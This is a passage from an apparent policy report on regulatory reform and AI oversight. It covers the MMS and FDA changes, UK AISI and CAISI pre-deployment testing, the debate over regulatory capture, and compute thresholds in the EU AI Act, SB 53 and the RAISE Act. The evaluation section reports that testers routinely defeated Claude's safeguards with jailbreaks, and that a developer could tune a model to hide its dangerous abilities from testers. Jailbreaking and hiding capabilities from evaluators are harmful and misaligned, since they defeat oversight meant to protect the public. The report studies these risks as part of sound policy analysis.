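Within a month of the blowout, the Interior Department announced that it would break up the MMS, and by October 2011 separate bodies handled leasing, safety and revenue. Safety management systems became compulsory in 2010. This separation outlasted several changes of government, but the rules changed more often. The department tightened its requirements for preventing blowouts in 2016, loosened some of them under President Trump in 2019 and restored some under President Biden in 2023. Congress's auditor, the Government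 Accountability Office, found in 2016 that the new safety bureau was still using investigation procedures from before the disaster.

In September 2012, Japan replaced its nuclear regulator with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which sits outside the economy ministry. It can apply new standards to old plants, and in 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because of a possible active fault beneath it. By the end of that year, only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the disaster were back in use. A 2023 law weakened part of the reform by moving decisions on how long reactors may operate to the economy ministry and letting plants exclude years spent offline from the 60-year limit. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change.

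Congress did not replace the 510(k) route, which is still how most devices that need FDA review reach the American market. In 2016 the FDA did require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips, and manufacturers stopped selling them in the United States. The requirement came almost six years after DePuy's recall and about 28 years after the FDA had put such implants in the highest risk class. In 2018 the FDA said that nearly a fifth of cleared devices relied on a comparison with a product more than ten years old. Device makers' fees covered 11% of the cost of the device programme in 2003 and 44% in 2023.

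The drug deadlines are looser than they were. The FDA began following them less strictly in 2008, and since 2012 the deadline for an entirely new drug has been counted from 60 days after the company applies. Congress has also let the agency spend fees on monitoring drugs after approval, which the 1992 law did not allow. A proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 would let reviewers extend a deadline once, by three months, when a company needs time to fix problems at a factory, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026).

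The way the FDA and industry set these terms has changed less. Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*, reported that they needed 127 negotiating sessions for the new agreement, and the biotechnology trade body BIO (2026) describes itself as a lead negotiator. Consumer groups had their sixth consultation meeting in April 2026, where the FDA (2026) presented an agreement it had already drafted. The groups asked for more attention to public health outcomes and for independent researchers to have access to data. The agreement also provides for an outside assessment of how the FDA reviews new drugs. Arnold & Porter describe its aim as reducing avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions. Such an assessment could fail to determine whether drugs approved just before a deadline are still more likely to cause harm.

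## The first government AI evaluators, 2023 and 2024

The officials who began testing AI models in 2023 could not block a product's release, as the FDA can, and before a model's release they saw only what its developer agreed to show them. The US government imposed one legal duty on developers in this period, to report on their largest training runs, but the order that created it lasted less than 15 months.

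### Promises in Washington and London

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to red-team their products and make sure they were safe before release, but JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* notes that these promises were non-binding. The red-teaming could be internal, external or both, so a company could keep its promise without showing the model to any outsider. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, which excluded every model already on sale. In CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), Paul Scharre, the think tank's director of studies, called the commitments a valuable first step but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

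In May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who each agreed to let officials test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", but nobody had yet worked out what that meant in practice. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and turned its small testing task force into UK AISI, with £100 million of public money. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the institute access to unreleased models, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*.

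CAISI, then called US AISI, began at about the same time with roughly a tenth of the money. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and grew out of Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023.

### What Executive Order 14110 made compulsory

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for the sake of national defence. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) told the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models above a set amount of training computation. They had to report:

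- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where these were and how powerful they were.

These reports were compulsory, but the reporting section did not require a developer to give the government a model or to wait for permission to release it. Until NIST wrote testing guidance, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself, so a company that had run no such tests would have had no results to report. This requirement could reduce information capture, because a developer could no longer lawfully keep a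 bad result to itself. But officials would still have depended on the company to look for the danger, much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024). The bureau did not propose a standing rule until September 2024, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Comments closed on 11 October, less than a month before the presidential election, and a federal rule tracker still lists the rule as a proposal.

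The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that Biden had exceeded his authority by using the Defense Production Act to regulate a technology, because earlier presidents had used it for shortages of physical goods.

### Bargaining over access

The British negotiators first asked for the weights of the companies' models. With them, UK AISI could have examined a model from the inside and tested it on secure government computers for knowledge of classified subjects. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property, and handing them to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials decided they could run their planned tests by sending the model questions, and they dropped the request. TIME reports that they privately came to see it as a mistake.

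The government testers still worried that companies would watch the tests, since the models ran on company servers. A developer that knew the questions could adjust a model to hide its dangerous abilities. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to ask testers to identify themselves. In return, the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, explained that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, because a model that can plan advanced experiments on one virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

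Dropping the request for weights looks like a reasonable compromise, because the security worry was real and UK AISI had neither the staff nor the equipment to study them. But Irving also said that ruling out dangers with more confidence would take experiments that only the companies could run, given the access UK AISI had. The concession would therefore limit the institute more as its skills improved. He said it would ask again, "more intensely", if it needed the weights.

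In 2024 even the basic promise of early access seemed to be failing. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared its models with UK AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement." Late changes to a model make such testing harder, but Google DeepMind had managed it. Meta may never have promised access, since the Ada Lovelace Institute does not list it among the companies that did.

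The UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) published its first results in May 2024, and they covered only models that were already public, according to its *Our fourth progress report*. Cooperation improved soon afterwards. Anthropic let the institute test a nearly finished version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June, and UK AISI passed the results to CAISI. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* suggests that the access may have been shallow, because Anthropic described its methods for getting the model to stop refusing as internal. This is weak evidence because it is inferred from what the company left out.

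On 29 August CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). CAISI would receive major new models before and after release, do joint research with the companies, and work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as not legally binding. Bloomberg Government (2024), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety*, noted that they came during a growing push for regulation, including a controversial bill in California. The timing alone does not show that the companies were trying to make a law look unnecessary, though a sceptic might suspect it.

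### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and the second covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. CAISI and UK AISI ran separate tests and compared their findings. They tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, but tested safeguards only in Claude. Staff from the National Security Agency and other US agencies helped CAISI test o1. The institutes said only that they had access for "a limited period", so outsiders cannot tell whether they had days or weeks.

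Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. The evaluators' software gave the model a task and a list of tools, ran each command it proposed on an isolated computer, and showed it the result, until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. In CAISI's hacking test, o1 had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. It solved 45% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, and 35% on an average single attempt. Attackers can usually try more than once too, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to the danger.

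The table gives the scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, each beside the best score among the older models in the same test.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
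| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving other AI models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Some of these differences mean very little. Claude solved 13 of the 40 public challenges and the best older model solved 14, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. With so few tasks, the standard error on Claude's score is about seven points. The result for o1 is more convincing because it solved every challenge that any older model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

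One of the figures for o1 is also in doubt. NIST's summary gives o1 a score of 36% on the apprentice tasks, ten points below the best older model, but US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report 46% for both models in the full technical report. Outsiders can see the discrepancy only because the institutes published both documents.

In biology, CAISI found that Claude did worse than human experts on most kinds of multiple-choice research question. When CAISI gave Claude specialist software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI kept its biology findings for both models private.

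The most worrying result was that Claude's safeguards often failed. CAISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and most of them worked. UK AISI added some of its own and could routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes said this was consistent with earlier research on other models. They shared their findings with Anthropic before the release, but the public learned of them only four weeks after it, on 19 November.

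The institutes did not run the same test on o1. They received a version that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one, so a safeguard test might have revealed little about the public version. The version they tested also made mistakes when using software tools. The institutes adapted their software to compensate, but warned that a better-tuned o1 might score higher on many of the tests.

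US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged these limits in their technical report on Claude, writing that nobody should take the results as a sign that a model was safe or suitable for release. They had tested for a narrow set of dangers and spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. They expected users with more time to find further ways to improve the model's performance and defeat its safeguards. They wrote that longer tests with more resources would support firmer conclusions.

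There was also no agreed standard for judging the work. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, pointed out that rewording a question could substantially alter a model's score, and that weak statistics could leave a real capability undetected. An evaluator under pressure could easily have chosen a more lenient method without breaking any rule.

### The argument over voluntary access

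Voluntary access let governments start quickly. Sunak obtained his promises at a single meeting, whereas the Labour government elected in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had not put them before Parliament by January 2025. Evaluators who had waited for that law would have missed the chance to practise on unreleased models. The UK AI Safety Institute reported in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests had taken thousands of hours to build and that it had evaluated 16 models. According to TIME, at least three of its tests took place before the models were released.

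Supporters also value the trust that an evaluator gains by having no power to punish. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that UK AISI should not become a regulator, because becoming one would threaten its standing as an independent technical body.

But a company can withhold what it grants voluntarily. Irving told TIME that UK AISI wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". UK AISI welcomed the government's plan to put it on a statutory footing, as a step towards the power and independence it needed. These positions can be reconciled, because a law could oblige companies to provide models and deeper access while leaving decisions about release to someone else.

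The evidence from 2023 and 2024 shows that evaluators had a motive to be lenient, but it does not show that they were lenient. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly skipped early testing at first, apparently without any penalty, and both had submitted models by the end of 2024. That was progress, though it depended on the companies' continued willingness to take part. The institutes also published an unflattering finding about Claude's safeguards, which counts against the idea that they were too timid to criticise. However, UK AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, so this published finding may not be typical.

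### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, in an order that also cancelled other Biden policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order's reporting duty was easy to remove because it had no statute of its own and no final rule behind it. The revocation is weak evidence of capture because an elected president did it openly.

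The voluntary arrangements outlasted the compulsory one. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the access agreements were part of the order. CAISI stayed open, and Whittaker writes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in October 2025 that they were still working with it and UK AISI to test and strengthen their safeguards.

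## Who is accused of capturing AI policy, 2023 to 2026

The companies that bargained over early access to their models were also trying to influence laws that might make such access compulsory. Critics, several of whom also have money at stake, accuse them of capturing AI policy in two opposite ways. Some say that leading developers promote safety rules to burden smaller rivals and the makers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, which would be entry-barrier capture. Others say that developers weaken rules, delay them or strip them of substance, which would be corrosive capture.

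### Safety rules as a barrier to rivals

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability. He also said new rules should not hold back small companies or open-source projects. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who also testified, warned that Congress might produce rules that changed little despite appearing to do something, but were burdensome enough to keep small companies out.

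Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, made the same accusation in an essay the next month. He borrowed an old story about the prohibition of alcohol, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because it removed their legal competitors. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, and Hassabis disagreed.

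Meta was giving away the weights of its Llama models at the time, so it had more to lose than most from limits on open release. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, including Andreessen's and LeCun's, that seem to serve the accuser's interests, though such accusations can still be correct.

The charge is most plausible for open models, because a rule can exclude them without costing anyone much money. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers of open models often cannot monitor how people use them, and that anyone who has the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with little computing power. If a law required constant monitoring and safeguards that users could not remove, a developer that keeps its model on its own servers could comply by doing more of what it already does,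 but even a company as rich as Meta would have to keep its weights private. Such a law might still be justified if removable safeguards were dangerous enough, so its effect on open models would not prove a bad motive.

The dispute intensified again in October 2025, after Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the technology he was helping to build. David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising President Trump on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

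Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a week later in a public statement. He said that Anthropic had long preferred a single national standard but had supported SB 53, a California transparency law, in the meantime. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

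The exemption is good evidence against the claim about start-ups, since a company that wanted to keep them out would have wanted the law to cover them. It is weaker evidence where large rivals with open models are concerned, because they get no exemption. But Sacks's claim needs more support than a company's backing for a bill. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, he would have to show that Anthropic's lobbying caused an appreciable part of the state legislation and that the legislation harmed the public.

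### Whether developers want barriers at all

Ball argues that technology companies have seldom asked for rules to shield them from competitors, and calls them "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats". The only evidence he cites is an article by the legal scholar Lina Khan about how Amazon grew by finding ways around existing antitrust law. One company's success in getting around existing law is weak evidence of what the whole industry has lobbied for.

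Ball worries more about other interest groups. Teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies all have reason to fear AI, and a single powerful regulator would give them one place to press for limits on it. They might, for example, demand that a licensed professional check a model's advice. This could harm the public in much the same way as regulatory capture, though it would not fit Carpenter and Moss's definition, because these groups are not the regulated industry. Ball prefers competing private overseers to a single regulator.

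Only three of the 17 expert interviews that Wei and colleagues conducted in early 2024 touched on companies using AI policy to affect competition. One expert said that developers were not trying to build barriers to entry because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. That reason is now out of date, since by October 2025 Amodei was defending Anthropic by pointing to its customers.

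An economist at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. A $10 million compliance cost would add only 1% to that bill, but it would double the costs of a company that spends $10 million adapting somebody else's model. Whether a rule keeps competitors out therefore depends heavily on which companies it covers.

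A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would cost them little and force competitors to meet the same standard.

### Weak rules and voluntary promises

The interviewees more often feared weak rules or no rules. Their examples included exemptions for particular companies and laws that put duties on the businesses using a model instead of its developer. The table shows the number of interviews in which interviewees identified each channel of influence as important.

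| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Arguing that regulation would cost the US an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of training data |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians who want to be close to a famous chief executive |
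| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's promise to fund sympathetic candidates |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Delaying the work of a standards body |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending an agency a large number of comments |

Agenda-setting can look like helpful expertise. The former staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows far more statistics and can always produce new ones. Companies have also helped pay for technically trained staff in Congress. Those staff can prevent badly designed laws, but the former staffer thought they also made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely.

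These counts measure how often experts thought a channel mattered, not how much it changed policy. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which were important, which may have prompted some answers. They did not choose interviewees at random, and no interviewee worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Interviews are still useful because much lobbying happens in private and leaves few records. Most experts did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured.

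Wei and colleagues suggest building technical expertise in government and civil society, and funding researchers and auditors from sources outside the industry. They also recommend training government ethics offices to recognise conflicts of interest in AI, involving outside groups before officials draft a proposal, and setting reporting requirements that would let officials verify what companies tell them. They favour more disclosure of lobbying, though most interviewees doubted that it would be enough, and many thought targeted measures could do little about cultural capture.

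*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, argues that technical claims about safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI companies, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). A developer that publishes its own safety tests can say that a legal duty to test would add nothing, while still deciding which tests to run. Like Yew and Judge, Sacks is suspicious of companies that talk about safety, but he expects the talk to produce too much regulation rather than too little.

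Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) helps explain why both fears are credible. According to Dickinson, Metcalf argues that AI is susceptible to capture because innovation is rapid, access to information is unequal and resources are concentrated. Rapid change can make officials depend on companies for advice, because their own knowledge is soon out of date. When resources are concentrated, a few companies each have enough at stake to pay for lobbying, as Olson's theory predicts. These conditions only make capture easier, and a company could use them to obtain either a weak rule or a strict one that hurts its competitors.

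### Counting capture in news reports

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to measure how often different methods of influence appear in the news. They read 100 articles, of which 25 came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues sampled these from the 181 Reuters reports they judged relevant and credible.

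Two researchers separately read each article and marked which of 27 "capture mechanisms" it described. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, agreed on at least one for 44 and agreed on none for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances.

The most common category was influence on knowledge and public debate, which appeared in 55 articles. The second most common was breaking existing laws or stretching their meaning, especially laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labour. Birhane and colleagues also recorded the arguments used to justify industry influence. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles and complaints about red tape in 15.

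The choice of articles strongly affected these results. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but in 3% of the Reuters reports. Reuters may have had little to report about private lobbying, or the researchers in the forum may have shared the most alarming stories. In either case, the totals are not a reliable estimate of how common lobbying is. The Reuters reports from early 2025 contained about three mechanisms each, up from about two in the earlier periods, but changes in reporting could explain the rise.

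Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" very broadly. Their mechanisms include exaggerating what a technology can do, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking copyright law. A company that uses the first two may be trying to sway officials, but a news report of the attempt does not show that any official gave way. Breaking copyright law does not change the law. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how far capture occurs or what causes it, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* also includes a comment acknowledging that the findings do not establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of influence.

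The study is even less informative about entry barriers. None of its 27 mechanisms is specifically about seeking a strict law that rivals cannot afford to comply with. The closest concern dominant companies or groups of companies that set standards for everyone else.

### What companies tell regulators in writing

Tran and colleagues examined whether companies overwhelm officials with technical material, as Wagner feared. They used language models to identify the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

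Businesses cited fewer sources than any group except private individuals. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and research articles about eight times as often. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited 1.7 times as many sources and cited legal and government documents much more. Businesses may be leaving the formal arguments to their associations.

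Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also found that 38 organisations made 55% of all citations to a commenter's own work. Ten of the organisations were businesses, and 13 were civil society groups.

These findings are evidence against Wagner's fear of overload, but not against other kinds of information capture. A developer can gain an advantage by leaving important information about its model out of a comment, and counting citations would not reveal the omission. Wei and colleagues' interviewees were much more concerned about withheld information than about overload. Tran and colleagues also could not tell whether the comments changed any policy, since many of the consultations have not led to a rule.

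### Lobbying and election money

Lobbying on AI grew quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023. Industry had hired 85% of them. In federal disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on lobbying, up from about $1.8 million and $0.7 million in 2024. Meta reported about $26 million, although that covers all its lobbying. Companies name the bills and subjects they lobbied on in these disclosures, but do not have to state whether they wanted a rule to be stricter or weaker.

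Election spending gives a clearer idea of what donors want. Birhane and colleagues note that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, gave $250 million to pro-Trump groups before the 2024 election, though he had many interests besides AI. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a new super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums). It supports light national rules in place of differing state laws, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was putting $65 million into its own committees for state elections.

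Anthropic announced that month that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On these figures, the money for lighter regulation was more than nine times Anthropic's donation. The comparison is rough because it mixes money raised with money promised and leaves out Public First Action's other donors. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole industry wants strict rules to protect itself from competition.

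Anthropic could have made its donation because it feared its own technology or because it wanted to burden its rivals, so the donation does not settle the argument about its motives. Although a donation indicates what the donor wants, it does not show what a politician will do in return.

### What each accusation predicts

The two accusations can be tested against each other because they predict different rules and different allies.

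| | Entry-barrier capture | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule requires | Costly steps, such as a licence | Little, or only voluntary steps |
| Small developers | The rule covers them | The rule makes little difference to them |
| Open models | Hard or impossible to release legally | Exempt or lightly regulated |
| Leading developers | Support the rule in private as well as in public | Oppose the rule, or support it only in public |
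| After the rule takes effect | Fewer new competitors | Leading developers carry on much as before |

US federal policy looks more like corrosive capture. Three years after Altman proposed a licensing agency, the executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary review. This suggests that any campaign for a federal licence had failed, but it doesn't prove corrosive capture, because a president who disliked regulation might have chosen the same policy without lobbying. Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private, which fits corrosive capture better.

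Small companies may also seek weaker rules. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who joined the French start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the EU's AI Act. If he had succeeded, the exemption might have helped a new competitor, which someone worried only about entry barriers would have welcomed, but it might also have reduced public protection.

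The AI industry does not have a single position for a regulator to adopt. Companies that sell access to closed models have different interests from those that release their model weights for free, and the investors behind Leading the Future want different laws than Anthropic does. These disagreements can protect the public, because each side has a reason to expose the other's self-serving arguments, but they can also lead to a compromise between companies in which nobody has represented the public.

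Both accusations could be true of the same rule. Suppose a law required every developer to publish a safety plan like those the largest companies already publish. Those companies would have to change almost nothing, while a newcomer would have to hire people to write a plan. Marcus warned the Senate about something close to this in 2023. But the law might still be worth having if it stopped the largest companies from abandoning their plans when competition increased. To judge it, one would need to know what those companies did before the law, how much it cost newcomers, and whether it ever made a leading developer do something it would otherwise have avoided.

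## Which models the laws cover, 2023 to 2026

A coverage threshold is the amount of training computation, spending or revenue above which a rule applies to a model or developer. Lawmakers risk keeping new AI developers out if they set it too low and leaving the public unprotected if they set it too high. Between 2023 and 2026, the White House, the EU, California and New York all based their thresholds at least partly on training computation.

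### Why lawmakers count computation

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic operations. A developer can work out the total from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. Lawmakers write these totals as powers of ten, where 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros and 10²⁶ is ten times as much.

Computation is only a stand-in for danger, but a convenient one. The largest training runs have generally produced the most capable models, as California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted in July. A developer also knows before training how much computation it plans to buy, but it can find out what the model can do only by training and testing it. California's AI transparency law, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires officials reviewing the threshold to consider whether developers can tell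 in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the decision is, and whether outsiders can check it. Computation does well on the first two criteria, but outsiders often have to estimate it because companies keep the figures secret.

The table compares the main texts. SB 1047 was a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, and SB 53 is the narrower law he signed a year later. New York's RAISE Act appears twice because the governor and legislature agreed to rewrite it after it passed.

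| Text | Threshold | Who is covered | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies developing such a model or planning to | Report training plans, security measures and test results | January 2024 (revoked January 2025) |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Developers of general-purpose models presumed to pose "systemic risk" | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents | August 2025 (enforcement from August 2026) |
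| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Developers of such models and of heavily fine-tuned versions | Take reasonable care to prevent severe harm, and undergo audits | None (vetoed September 2024) |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of such models | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | January 2026 |
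| RAISE Act as passed | 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Developers that have spent over $100 million on training such models | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of severe harm | None (rewritten first) |
| RAISE Act as amended | 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers of such models | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |

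The EU's compute threshold is the least rigid. A developer whose model is above it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below it does. Of these texts, only the White House order had a separate threshold for biology. It was a thousand times lower than the order's general threshold, presumably because a small specialised model might help someone make a pathogen.

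### GPT-4, Grok 3 and GPT-5

The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 3, released in February 2025. GPT-4's total is twice the EU threshold but a fifth of the American one. Grok 3's is 46 times the EU threshold and 4.6 times the American one. The developer of a model like GPT-4 would have to meet the EU's strictest duties for general-purpose models, but California's SB 53 would not require it to publish anything about the model.

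Grok 3 used 23 times as much computation as GPT-4 and came out 23 months later, a growth rate of about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would take about 17 months to grow from the EU's threshold to the American one, which is ten times higher. A tenfold difference in a threshold may therefore amount to less than two years of progress, though two models are not enough to establish a trend. As long as training runs keep growing, a fixed threshold will cover more and more models without any change in the law.

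A company's best model may not be the one that took the most computation to train. Epoch AI found that OpenAI probably used less training computation for GPT-5, released in August 2025, than for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. OpenAI had put more of its effort into improving a smaller model after the initial training. Epoch AI expected the drop to be temporary.

Suppose a company trains one model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and then a better one with 8 × 10²⁵ (these figures are invented). Under SB 53 it would have to publish a report on the older, weaker model but not on its replacement, because the reports and the safety framework apply only to models above the law's threshold. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* is therefore only partly right to credit SB 53 with covering companies instead of models, although a developer that has trained one model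 above the threshold does count as a "frontier developer". Both models would be above the EU's threshold.

### What the count misses

Developers now do much of their work after a model's first training run. They fine-tune it on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Under SB 53, this later training counts toward the model's total. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and come under the law. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

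None of these thresholds counts the computation used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to reason or more attempts. OpenAI's o1, for example, solved more of CAISI's hacking challenges when it had ten attempts at each, without any further training. Training computation alone can therefore understate what an attacker with a large budget could do with a model.

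More efficient training methods are harder for the laws to deal with. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train could have an equally capable successor at 5 × 10²⁵ two years later, well below the American threshold. Developers can also distill models, training a small one on a larger one's answers. As passed, the RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

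A monetary threshold can also exclude models over time as computation gets cheaper. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its computation cost more than $100 million at market prices. If a run of 10²⁶ operations cost $150 million in one year and prices then halved, the same run would cost $75 million and not be covered. The bill would have let a state agency change the computation thresholds from 2027, but not the monetary ones.

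All this makes testing directly what a model can do look more attractive. Newsom wanted the law to assess a system's actual risks, and the White House chose a classified test of cyber capabilities for its order of June 2026. But the quality of a capability test depends on the people running it, and a developer cannot be sure of the result in advance. It may be better for officials to use computation to choose which models to look at first, and then use tests to decide what happens next. They would still need the power to include a model below the computation threshold, as the Commission can.

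### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. An early draft applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to any model that could "perform similarly", which would have included equally capable models trained more cheaply. In a coalition letter that May, SIIA (2024), a software trade association, complained of "overbroad, vague, and impractical" standards and gave this definition as an example. Later drafts dropped the clause and added the $100 million minimum. The objection had some merit, since a developer would have struggled to know whether its model was similar enough, but without the clause the bill no longer covered cheaply trained models with the same abilities.

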